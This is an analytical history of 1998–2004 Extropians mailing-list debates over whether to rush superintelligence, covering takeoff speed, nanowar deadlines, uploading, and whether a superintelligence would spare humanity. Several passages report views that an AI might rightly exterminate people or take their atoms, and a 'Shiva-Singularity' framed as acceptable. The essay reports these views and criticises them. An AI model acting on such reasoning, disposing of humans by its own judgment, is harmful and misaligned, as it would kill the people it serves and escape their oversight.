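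The bottleneck argument undermines the promise that help would come "in seconds", but it does not always weaken the case for haste. If a cure always takes seven years once the machine exists, building the machine a year sooner still delivers the cure a year sooner. The argument weakens the case for haste only where people could do some of the slow work beforehand, for example by collecting data or testing treatments, so that a later superintelligence had less left to do. That was close to Leitl's and Wakfer's complaint about cryonics.

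### Positive feedback and crossed purposes

Hanson criticised the doubling example on the list as well. He pointed out that the number of people developing computer hardware had grown over the previous half century without a matching fall in the time each doubling took. Yudkowsky replied on 18 September that he had meant the example to illustrate explosive growth, not to describe a plausible future. His real argument was that once technology can increase intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. He added that anyone who studied positive feedback, from biologists to marketing people, would confirm that it speeds things up enormously. That is true, but Hanson was asking whether the feedback would be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work, and Yudkowsky's general point could not answer that.

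Yudkowsky thought that with a computer as powerful as the brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he could build a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. The last step depended on what he called fast infrastructures, chiefly nanotechnology, which would let a superintelligence act on the physical world nearly as fast as it thought. He admitted to having only an amateur's knowledge of nanotechnology and relied on Drexler's claims about it. His reply to the bottlenecks More had raised therefore depended on the part of the forecast he knew least about. Bostrom thought that if superintelligence arrived without nanotechnology, the world might still change radically in a very short time, but nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

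Much of the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky was unproductive because they were addressing different questions. Hanson asked how fast the world economy would grow, and Yudkowsky asked how fast one machine could improve itself. A machine could become vastly more intelligent in an afternoon without the economy growing any faster for some time.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also pictured self-improvement differently. Hanson imagined one AI working down a list of ideas. Yudkowsky (1998), in a reply he forwarded to the mailing list, imagined human programmers building a series of AIs, each of which would either reach its full potential within hours or get stuck on work that would take centuries. In that case, Hanson's diminishing returns might explain why one AI stalled, but they wouldn't rule out a later one reaching its full potential.

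Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counted as evidence. When Hanson asked what Yudkowsky was reasoning from, if not other cases of growing intelligence, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing" (quoted in Hanson 1998, *Singularity*). Yudkowsky believed that a few big insights had produced most progress in AI. Hanson objected that, if so, Yudkowsky should be able to fit them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky responded with a new paper that challenged the idea that evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations. Hanson's argument was stronger in this exchange, since Yudkowsky's design was untested and a finding about evolution reveals little about how programmers make progress. But Hanson's cases all came from human minds and institutions, and Yudkowsky was claiming that a mind able to rewrite itself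 would behave differently.

Hanson was disappointed with Vinge too. Vinge reduced his position to the claims that a few more years of progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress this intelligence made would be harder to understand than past advances. He still thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, followed by no Singularity at all because people never learned to manage complex software. Hanson concluded that Vinge had strong opinions about speed but was not willing to defend them.

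### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the argument again ten years later in a long series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The book uses "foom" to mean an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He thought the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart offered a fair test of this idea. In 1962 Engelbart had proposed using computers to improve his team's tools, including the tools for making tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Yet it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and by the early 1970s it had lost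 most of its funding. Hanson thought the team fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that the important factor was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its further growth. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers but didn't improve their brains, he said, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence it used to make improvements. Hanson said he was not sure he understood the term "recursivity".

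By then they were arguing mainly about whether a single small project could overtake everyone else. The answer matters a great deal for safety, but the benefit premise doesn't require one project to pull ahead. If thousands of companies shared their insights and improved together, as Hanson expected, they might cure diseases just as quickly as a single project would.

The relationship Hanson had challenged Yudkowsky to define in 1998 was still undefined after the debate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated it as an open question how much ability a mind gains by working on its own improvement, which he called the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". He proposed that each side draw its expected returns as a curve and state which curves history had already ruled out. Such a curve would show how fast an AI could improve itself. To predict when the AI would cure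 a disease, researchers would also have to estimate how long the laboratory work and trials would take.

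## The claim that AI must arrive before other dangerous technologies

Even if a superintelligence took years to cure anything, building it quickly could still be worthwhile if humanity would otherwise destroy itself first. This is the competing-danger premise, and Yudkowsky thought the danger was molecular nanotechnology. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity*. He counted an event as a complete failure only if it killed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He wrote that a war with billions of deaths would "probably" be at least a partial failure.

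### Why nanotechnology set the deadline

Nanomachines could build copies of themselves, and list members used "grey goo" to mean runaway copiers that would consume the living world. Yudkowsky worried less about such an accident than about war. In January 1999 he called "active shields", protective swarms of nanomachines, "a pipe dream", in a passage that another subscriber, Billy Brown, quoted in reply. Yudkowsky thought the shields might stop malfunctioning machines but would always lose to military ones.

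He expected nanoweapons to be more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unnoticed and better suited to a first strike. Nuclear powers hold back because each expects the other to retaliate. He thought this restraint would fail with nanoweapons, and that a country that saw a rival nearing the technology might even launch its nuclear missiles first.

Yet in the plan's appendix on "navigation", his word for choosing between possible futures, he admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos". He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through, or of how long the software for each stage would take to develop.

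In the same appendix, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. Drexler had predicted nanotechnology for 2015. Yudkowsky gave it even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved that date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. AI would therefore arrive about ten years after nanotechnology, but he thought money could speed it up fairly easily. He considered uploading too far behind to catch up. He advised people who would rather see uploaded humans become the first Powers not to sabotage AI projects, because the infighting would only make nanowar more likely.

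The plan also covered what to do if nanotechnology came first. Supporters were to prepare self-sustaining survival stations, most likely in space, and put the survival of the species ahead of that of individuals, "including ourselves". They were also to design a crude seed AI in advance, to run on the extremely powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. He considered this the most effective precaution because the Singularity might then come soon after those computers did. If a nuclear war came first, a store of AI research in Australia might help the survivors do better the next time.

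These fallbacks weaken the claim that AI had to come first. Yudkowsky thought that if a station survived, its inhabitants would eventually build an AI, so losing the race would not necessarily mean losing everything. The length of the gap between nanotechnology and superintelligence also mattered, because a war that could happen in ten years might not have time to happen in a few weeks. In January 1999 Dan Clemmensen, who thought that nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence, asked why anyone was discussing attack and defence at all.

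### The exchange with Paul Hughes

In December 1998, Paul Hughes, another Extropian, asked for a concise explanation of why people shouldn't slow everything down and approach the Singularity carefully. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that as technology advances, it takes fewer resources to create a Singularity or to destroy the world, and that one person with nanotechnology could do either. He argued that any agreement to go slowly would give both well-meaning and malicious people "excellent motives" to cheat.

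He argued that a small, trustworthy group could not get nanotechnology first and keep it from everyone else, because developing the tools would take so many researchers that one of them would cheat. He also argued that delay would not remove any of the technological risks. People could already blow up the world, and every extra year gave them another chance to do it. Each year also used up resources, which would increase global tensions.

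Extra years do add risk. At a hypothetical steady risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one fatal war in twenty years would be about 18 per cent. But the annual risk need not stay the same. The argument about cheating also creates a problem for Yudkowsky. If the resources needed for a Singularity keep falling and somebody always cheats, a careless team may build a superintelligence before a careful one does. That gives the careful team a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to expect that the team will have to skip precautions.

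Hughes said that if a slower path to a friendly Singularity was impossible, anyone who cared about staying alive should embrace a rapid one. Yudkowsky replied that, as best he understood it, this was the case. He had no particular love of speed, and a few days later Hughes quoted him as writing that he would hardly be disillusioned if people could "slowly and unhurriedly grow into Powers".

### The estimates of March 1999

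In March 1999 Yudkowsky estimated when superintelligence and nanowar would arrive, and his estimates survive in a reply by den Otter. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence was 2020, and the most optimistic date for his own project was 2006. He expected nanowar before 2015, and possibly as early as 2003, so it came first on both his realistic and his earliest dates. He gave den Otter these estimates to explain why he wasn't picky about the kind of Singularity he would accept.

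A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reprints more of the message. Yudkowsky wrote in the message that, from an altruistic perspective, he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a hurry only because waiting gave humanity more time to wipe itself out. On that reasoning, the prospect of losing his grandparents would not have justified haste, though he later appealed to it in *The Singularitarian Principles*.

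He did not explain how he arrived at the 30 per cent. A year later den Otter challenged him over another 30 per cent estimate, this one of a person's chance of surviving if AI came first. Yudkowsky replied, as den Otter quoted him, that he had pulled the number "out of thin air". His dates also changed, and by March 2000 he was calling a seed AI before 2015 "a realistic possibility" (Yudkowsky 2000, *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*).

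### Den Otter's reply

Den Otter accepted much of the danger from nanoweapons but thought Yudkowsky was pursuing a worse one, superintelligence. In his reply of 25 March, he described the two threats as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He argued that nanoweapons were fairly simple machines in the hands of ordinary people, whereas a superintelligence would be completely unpredictable and everyone would be at its mercy. Whether it would harm anyone was a separate dispute. He proposed leaving for Mars when the trouble started and continuing research on uploading there.

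Den Otter set out the difference most clearly in November 1999. He wrote that as long as humans controlled the nanomachines, people could fight them with other nanomachines, burn them with nuclear weapons, fool their sensors, kill their operators or run away, which he called "a reasonably fair fight". Spike Jones, the subscriber he was answering, was less sure that people could run away, because "Nanobots travel better than we do."

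Yudkowsky dismissed the Mars colony as impractical. He thought people might at most manage an orbiting colony that used nanotechnology to support itself, which resembles the survival stations he proposed nine months later. Brown also doubted the plan, arguing that a colony would need several million people to advance technology by itself. Den Otter replied that the colony only had to last the few decades until uploading was possible, and he thought a couple of hundred specialists with nanotechnology could manage that. They agreed that distance would protect a colony only from a "dumb" disaster, because a smart one, as Brown put it, would build its own spacecraft and come looking for the survivors.

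Yudkowsky's main answer was that no available option avoided both dangers. He would rather risk a Power than "ravenous goo", because the Power might be benevolent and the goo certainly would not be. In March 2000 den Otter conceded that rushing AI would make sense if nanotechnology was relatively easy and quickly became uncontrollable, and if AI was much easier to achieve than upgrading humans. He called rushing AI under those conditions "a last desperate effort of a dying race". Yudkowsky replied that he thought this was the situation. By then they disagreed largely about a forecast for nanotechnology, which neither of them had any good way to check.

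### When hurrying improves the odds

In the short version that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky accepted a significant chance that AI would wipe people out. He argued that people would have to face that chance sooner or later, and that facing it sooner left less time for something else to kill them first. This is correct if the danger from AI is the same whenever it arrives. But if extra years of research would make AI safer, hurrying helps only if it lowers the danger from other causes by more than it raises the danger from AI.

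Suppose another technology has a chance *n* of destroying humanity before superintelligence arrives, and superintelligence has a chance *a* of doing so when it comes. Suppose also that a superintelligence that spares humanity removes the other danger. The chance of survival is then (1 − *n*) × (1 − *a*). All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | Choice | *n* | *a* | Chance of survival |
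|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology is close | Hurry | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| Nanotechnology is close | Wait | 40% | 20% | 48% |
| Nanotechnology is distant | Hurry | 2% | 30% | 69% |
| Nanotechnology is distant | Wait | 10% | 20% | 72% |

The danger from AI is the same in both situations, but the better choice depends on how close nanotechnology is. If it is close, hurrying is better, because waiting would give only a 60 per cent chance of survival even if it made AI perfectly safe. If it is distant, the added safety is worth the wait. Someone who is right about AI could therefore still give bad advice because they are wrong about nanotechnology.

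Yudkowsky gave an example of this kind of arithmetic in the appendix. He imagined one action with a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity, and another with chances of 20 and 45 per cent. Which action is better depends on the value of a future with neither event. If nanowar is worth 0 and the Singularity 1, the second action is better whenever such a future is worth more than a third.

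He wrote that he had never done such sums, because getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough for "unambiguous advice". He thought navigation was the wrong method if small changes in the assumptions altered the answer. By that standard, navigation could not settle the case in the table, where *n* changes by only a factor of four or five.

### The nanowar that did not come

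By the end of 2015 there had been no nanowar, and the self-copying machines needed to fight one did not exist. Yudkowsky's 30 per cent chance of survival allowed for a lucky escape, but humanity survived because the technology had not arrived. His forecasts for AI were also too early. In October 2000, according to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, the Singularity Institute expected its AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

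If the Institute had succeeded on that schedule, everyone would have faced the risks of an early superintelligence in order to avoid a war that never came. The failed forecast shows how much harm a mistaken deadline could do, but it doesn't refute the general premise, since some other technology might really be about to destroy the world.

The post also mocks the habit of using enormous stakes to make up for weak forecasts. If 10⁵² future lives depend on stopping the nanobots, even a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of stopping them is worth a trillion lives. At $3,000 per life saved, that would justify spending $3 quadrillion on friendly AI, though the author asks for only $1 million a year.

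### Bostrom's differential technological development

The premise soon appeared in academic work. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) roughly ranked sudden disasters by how likely they were to cause extinction, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. He thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it, so there would probably be a period of vulnerability. Regulation would be difficult because the technology needed no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories.

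Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this differential technological development. He argued that defences against nanoweapons should come before the weapons, and that people should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

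Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up. It could advise on policy and help people develop defences sooner after the first dangerous nanobots appeared. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it mattered that superintelligence came from uploaded humans. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that if nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive its risks and then those of superintelligence, whereas if superintelligence comes first, humanity may face only the risks of superintelligence. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be the way to minimise overall risk.

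Facing two risks in turn is worse than facing one only if the delay does not make the second risk smaller. Bostrom also calls for both care and speed without saying how much of one to give up for the other, which is the choice a developer would face. The principle itself is neutral, since someone who ranks AI as the most dangerous technology can use it to argue for slowing AI and speeding up research on AI safety.

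Bostrom also saw more scope than Yudkowsky did for controlling nanotechnology. He imagined a coalition of states that would restrict and monitor its use until defences were ready, and would force other countries to join if persuasion failed. If such a coalition could work, the world would have another way to survive the period of vulnerability, and less need to race towards superintelligence.

### Pandemics in place of nanowar

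Today the premise involves engineered pandemics and similar threats instead of nanowar, and advanced AI is supposed to protect people from them. The evidence for the biological danger is firmer than the evidence for nanowar. Bostrom reported that Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans, but it raised the concern that a similar change might make smallpox deadlier.

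Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap procedure that an ordinary person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He writes that nobody knows of one today but thinks people will probably discover some eventually. Yudkowsky similarly told Hughes that destroying the world was becoming easier, but Nielsen expects superintelligence to greatly speed up the discovery of such recipes. Even a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm if it served a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone.

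This removes the table's assumption that reaching superintelligence sooner lowers the other danger. If AI helps people design pathogens before it helps them build defences, hurrying could raise both risks. A supporter can answer that the same system might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to manufacture it and get it to everyone before the disease reached them. Nielsen points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin can depend on what already exists, such as immunity in the population. Societies can start on some of those protections, including the vaccines and sensors on Bostrom's list, without waiting for a superintelligence.

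## The dispute of 1999 and 2000 over whether a superintelligence would spare humanity

Yudkowsky and den Otter agreed that a superintelligence could do whatever it liked with humanity. They disagreed about what it would choose to do, and therefore about the benevolence premise. They argued in two long threads on the Extropians list, "Yudkowsky's AI (again)" in March 1999 and "longevity vs singularity" that July and August, and were still arguing in January 2000.

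Yudkowsky wanted to hurry the development of superintelligence even though he was unsure whether it would spare humanity. In March he told another subscriber, Michael Lorrey, that predicting how the Powers would treat people was "a fifty-fifty coinflip".

### Why den Otter expected the worst

In late July, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted at length, den Otter wrote that he could not imagine even an early superintelligence bothering to help humans, who would be so slow and messy by comparison. He noted that people don't respect ants. He argued that evolution had given humans altruism and honour because they were weak and had to cooperate, and that a mind able to rewrite itself would drop such handicaps. He thought it would then see humans as "annoying microbes" that might produce a competitor, and would not stop until it controlled everything.

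More found this puzzling. He wrote that by the same reasoning, adults should keep children ignorant, because educated children will compete with them. He would see Africa's rise as a gain for the rest of the world, and he thought superintelligences would likewise gain from having more people to trade with. Den Otter answered that cooperation is for the weak, and that a mind able to manufacture more of itself would get nothing from peers. They would leave it worse off, because they would use up resources and might have hostile goals.

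More's economic argument holds for parties that can't seize each other's property. A rich country gains from trading with a poor one even if it does everything better, but a conqueror might gain more by taking the land. More did not explain what would stop a superintelligence from doing that. Yudkowsky did not supply an explanation either, since he agreed with den Otter that a superintelligence would need no peers. Phil Osborn, another subscriber, argued that an isolated mind would gradually go insane without other minds to respond to it. Yudkowsky replied that human minds need an outside world but minds in general do not.

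Den Otter had already concluded in March that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, whether it began as a human or an AI. He preferred no Singularity to one in which he did not personally become a Power, and he thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

### Altruism as the default

Yudkowsky thought den Otter had made a good argument but hadn't carried it far enough. If all human emotions existed for evolutionary purposes, so did selfishness. In September he wrote up the dispute as a short dialogue, in which "Otter" declares every emotion arbitrary "except selfishness, which alone is meaningful".

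His own position was that "Altruism is the default state of intelligence". He wrote that selfishness takes extra work, because a selfish mind needs a picture of the world in which it matters more than other beings. A picture without that exception is simpler, and he appealed to Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simpler explanation.

Den Otter replied that a mind has to survive to do anything else, so some selfishness must be rational. Yudkowsky pointed out that this holds for most goals but not all, since someone who wants to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die for it. Even where survival is useful, it is only a means, and den Otter had treated it as an end.

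Yudkowsky was right that reason alone doesn't require selfishness, but even a superintelligence with an unselfish goal might still have a use for the atoms in human bodies. Bostrom made this point in March to Billy Brown, who couldn't see a Power caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom wrote that if the Power would be better off with human atoms, "however slightly", everyone could be dead unless people had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical.

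Yudkowsky also used "altruism" in an odd sense, to mean acting on what is right, and he expressly excluded working for the benefit of other beings. Den Otter complained, fairly, that this was just common sense and that Yudkowsky should find another word. The definition explains how Yudkowsky could think altruism was the natural state of a mind and still give humanity only even odds of survival, since the right thing for a superintelligence to do might not include keeping people alive.

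Yudkowsky chose 50 per cent because he did not know the answer. He said his estimate was 30 per cent on some days and 10 or 70 on others, so he might as well split the difference. His main evidence was the absence of any sign of Powers from older civilisations. He asked why a hungry one had not already eaten the Earth, and why one that was kind to species like ours had not sent help. Den Otter suggested that humans might be the first intelligent species, but Yudkowsky was 95 per cent certain they were not.

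In January 2000 den Otter also used 50 per cent, as the chance that AIs would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied. "What changed your mind?" Den Otter still thought the true figure was much higher, but had picked a less controversial one for the sake of discussion. He added that survival might not be good, since a superintelligence might keep people alive and torture them, or strand them in "some backwater simulation", so the chance of a really good outcome was only 25 per cent. He had halved the number by splitting survival into good and bad outcomes. Giving equal odds to every unknown outcome can produce almost any answer, depending on how the outcomes are divided, and Yudkowsky's coin flip has the same weakness.

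### Uploading first

Den Otter proposed instead that humans themselves become the first superintelligences. In *IA vs. AI was*, Hughes (1999) quoted den Otter's message of 22 July, which called Yudkowsky's approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Hughes agreed. He had long favoured amplifying human intelligence over building AI, and felt that this put him in the minority among transhumanists. Yudkowsky replied that he used almost exactly the same words as den Otter to describe trying to slow the Singularity down.

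The plan was for a limited group to develop the technology and then upload all its members at the same time, so that nobody got ahead. Den Otter preferred using neural interfaces to make the brain gradually "less organic" to scanning a brain and running the copy. He admitted that this was probably harder than building a conscious AI, so he wanted to put more effort into it and strongly discourage work on conscious machines. He would turn to AI only if everything else failed.

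Lorrey had suggested in March that society should screen the first candidates for ethics with lie detectors and require something like an oath of office, because he considered "god" an office. Den Otter thought dangerous people would fool the lie detectors or bribe the examiners, and that even the kindest person might turn into a genocidal Power. These are good objections, but they also apply to his own group. He trusted no one, and he conceded that after the simultaneous upload it would sooner or later be "every upload for himself".

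Yudkowsky thought the scheme was infeasible. He expected uploading to become possible about twenty years after AI, so den Otter would have to hold back both AI and nanowar until then. Copying a brain would also be easier than the next step, in which the upload would have to rebuild itself into something vastly more intelligent. Yudkowsky argued that human minds are too messy to undergo such changes without a high risk of "destructive insanity". He considered anyone who uploaded without a superintelligence to help a suicide volunteer.

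Den Otter answered that he would test the uploading procedure on animals and then on people, "preferably people who don't grasp the full potential of being uploaded". Once uploaded, he would test each change on a slowed-down copy of himself, then delete the copy or merge with it. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind this.

Yudkowsky also said that even for purely selfish reasons he would rather trust an AI than an uploaded human, himself included. He would not trust any mind, he wrote, "unless I could see the source code". Den Otter saw no reason to trust a flawed human creation more than the people who had programmed it. A seed AI rewrites its own code, and in February Yudkowsky had argued that superintelligences would largely ignore the goals they started with. If so, reading the original code would tell him very little about how the finished superintelligence would behave.

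Yudkowsky's best argument against den Otter was a dilemma. If a mind's motives don't survive its growth into a Power, den Otter gains nothing by going first, because the Power he becomes might not care about den Otter. If they do survive, then, as Yudkowsky put it, "you could use the same pattern to create a reliably benevolent Power", and nobody needs to upload first. Den Otter replied to an earlier form of this argument that he had changed a great deal since the age of two and was still himself, and that he wanted to experience the ascent personally. Wanting the experience is a reason to go himself, but it doesn't make the result any safer for him. The dilemma is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who was in a hurry, because if designers can fix a Power's motives in advance, they ought to spend time getting them right.

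### "10 times better"

On 25 July Yudkowsky put numbers on the choice, which Hughes quoted the next day:

| Event | Yudkowsky's description | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Den Otter is among the first six people to upload | "A-priori" | One in a billion |
| Den Otter is among the first six people to upload | "Extremely optimistic" | 1% |
| AIs are benevolent | "Extremely pessimistic" | 10% |

He concluded, "Therefore it's 10 times better to concentrate on AI." One in a billion meant six of the six billion people then alive. He had made a similar argument in March, saying that if only one human could ever become a Power, den Otter's chance of being that human was at most one in a hundred.

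The 10 per cent figure was not a true worst case, since Yudkowsky said a week later that it was simply what he believed on some days. Comparing the best case for one option with the worst case for the other is a sensible way to argue under uncertainty, but only if the worst case really is one. Hughes accepted both uploading figures but asked why anyone should expect AIs to be benevolent, and said he would remain unconvinced until he had an answer.

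The two percentages also measure different things. The 1 per cent is one man's chance of a place in the first group, while the 10 per cent is the chance that an AI, once built, treats everyone well. The comparison makes some sense for someone as self-interested as den Otter, who wanted to know which path gave him the better chance. But it can't show which path is better for humanity, because whether den Otter or a stranger gets the sixth place makes no difference to everyone else. For them, the chance that uploading turns out well is the chance that it comes first multiplied by the chance that the uploads then protect other people. With invented figures of 20 and 50 per cent, the result would be 10 per cent, the same as Yudkowsky's figure for AI. Yudkowsky's figure would also have to come down, because a nanowar might happen before anyone built an AI.

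Den Otter made part of this reply himself. He asked why the group should have six members when it could have 600 or 6,000. He argued that if the uploads kept their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and that otherwise humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. He put the chances at better than 10 per cent for everyone and up to 50 per cent for those directly involved, though he didn't derive these figures either. Yudkowsky thought it much more likely that the uploads' personalities would change beyond recognition. Uploading would then be no safer for humanity than AI, and much less likely to arrive before a war. This was a better argument than the one based on the ratio, and it depended on his forecast of when each technology would arrive.

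Den Otter also asked whether anyone would step into a machine that kills its user 90 per cent of the time and gives bliss the other 10. Yudkowsky answered that den Otter hadn't offered him better odds. Most people would prefer not to enter the machine, and Yudkowsky could dismiss that choice only because he believed nanotechnology would kill them if they stayed out.

### The option of making AI safer

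The 10 per cent in the comparison is fixed because, Yudkowsky wrote, "the probability of a friendly SI [superintelligence] is absolute". He suspected that den Otter liked the 1 per cent chance only because it looked like something one could increase. On Yudkowsky's view, AI researchers can affect when a superintelligence arrives but not how it behaves, so they may as well hurry. Yet in the same message he claimed to know how to program altruism into an AI.

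The calculation changes if researchers can affect how a superintelligence behaves. Work that raised the chance of benevolence from Yudkowsky's 50 per cent to 60 per cent would add ten percentage points, ten times the 1 per cent chance he allowed den Otter for uploading.

Bostrom had proposed such work in December 1998. He doubted that intelligence made a mind moral, and suggested giving a superintelligence strong moral drives and a moral system that placed great value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He feared that a rule to protect humans might define "human" so rigidly that people would live for ever in boredom and agony, forbidden to upload their minds. He gave such "coercions" a 1 per cent chance of leading to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He also thought that ensuring superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral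 as torturing children to death.

The worry about badly defined rules was serious, but Bostrom (1998) thought the risk was slim and that designers could reduce it further, for example with a clause allowing humans to overrule the other rules by democratic decision. When Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, Bostrom proposed climbing aboard early, while it was still slow, and getting into the driver's seat. He argued that even on Yudkowsky's moral view, protecting humans would be a wise insurance policy, because human life might turn out to have great moral value, and that the universe had enough resources to be generous. He added that he would not vote for engineering "our own martyrdom".

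### The sinking ship

In late July den Otter compared Yudkowsky to a man proudly punching holes in a sinking ship when he should have been looking for a life raft. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he rather liked the metaphor, except for the raft. He argued that humanity would sink whatever anyone did, because everything must either grow or die, and concluded, "So let's punch those holes and hope we can breathe water."

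Den Otter advised Yudkowsky to grow some gills first. "I'm not a gill-grower! I'm a ship-sinker!" he answered. "Fish grow gills! That's not my job!"

He meant this literally. In the same message he wrote that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived, only to know whether he was rationally opposed to the people who wanted it to survive. At the time he wasn't, because he thought AI was also humanity's best chance. He told the list that his first allegiance was not to humanity. Den Otter asked him what he hoped to achieve by being willing to kill everyone on Earth, himself included.

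Yudkowsky said that he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right". He thought that nobody, himself included, knew what was right, but that a superintelligence might find out. He did not favour human extinction as such. He would oppose anyone who tried to program it into the first AIs, just as he would oppose anyone who insisted on human survival at all costs, because he thought both were trying to second-guess a better mind.

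In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky considered what people should do if they somehow knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He wrote that this "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". He thought dying to create something better was much less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. He called the prospect far less attractive than the good outcome, endless growth for every human being, but said that the best available action is sometimes not a good one. Elsewhere, he suggested that superintelligences might be right to break people up for spare atoms, and that humans who understood the issues as well as the superintelligences did would agree and commit suicide.

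The comparison with old age is misleading because people who die of old age have had most of their lives and usually leave others behind, while extermination would also kill the children. Den Otter, for one, did not share the goal. He had written in March that objective morality could "kiss my ass" if it required him to die.

### A morality for the machine to discover

The willingness to accept extinction depends on believing there may be an objective morality, true for every mind, which humans don't yet know. Yudkowsky reasoned roughly that if nothing matters, all choices are equally good, so that possibility can't affect a decision. If something does matter, he argued, the sensible course is to create a mind able to discover it, and to let that mind decide even whether humans should continue to exist.

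Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that these are not the only possibilities. Some goals might matter only to whoever holds them. An AI might then be correct to value breaking Fabulich down for spare parts, even though he was also correct to object. The two would be in direct conflict despite both being rational and moral, and he would be right not to help build the AI. Yudkowsky replied the same morning that his design no longer assumed an objective morality. The AI would assume only that one option was the "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. But adding those words concedes Fabulich's point, because humans have no reason to die for an action that is correct only for the AI.

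Bostrom disputed the claim that people do not know what is right. In December 1998 he wrote that probably everyone on the mailing list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could name many more such truths. If people already know some moral truths, one may be that the survival of those now alive matters. Bostrom was "pretty sure" that it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if the delay dramatically increased everyone's chance of living through it, a judgment that contradicts the rule that sooner is always better. He thought that people could well face a real trade-off of this kind.

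Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a mind could work without being given any goals. Yudkowsky thought an AI could if it was able to reason about its own choices. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so an agent has to know what outcome it is trying to achieve. In the later essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky himself held that a mind stripped of every assumption would be "a rock" rather than an ideal philosopher.

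Even if there is an objective morality and a superintelligence discovers it, it might not act on it. Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise what is good but might not care, and that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Yudkowsky had granted that there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences weren't bound by morality, but in the lines Bostrom was answering he wrote, "I don't see any way of finding this out short of trying it." If they weren't bound by morality, nobody would be left to learn from the experiment. In December 2004 Yudkowsky called his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. He traced it to his childhood, when adults kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality and he got used to arguing that it did.

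## How Eliezer Yudkowsky came to reject his own argument

Yudkowsky gave up the benevolence premise gradually, between 2000 and late 2002. Each time he found a fault in his argument for building AI quickly, he repaired the argument and kept the plan. So for about two years he worked on how to make AI safe while still trying to build it as soon as he could. He described the change in a series of blog posts in September 2008, and parts of his account can be checked against several texts he wrote while it was happening.

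### A fallback morality

He had already revised the argument once, because of nanotechnology. *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) recalls that at nine he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up seeing history as a contest between scientists and the kind of people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines. In 1997 or 1998, while arguing with enthusiasts who thought nanotechnology would be easy to manage, he first realized that the whole species could die. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology. He had been planning to rush AI anyway, but now he had "a different reason". The competing-danger premise therefore began as a justification for a plan he already had. This doesn't make it false, but it may explain why he was content to base a deadline on such rough forecasts.

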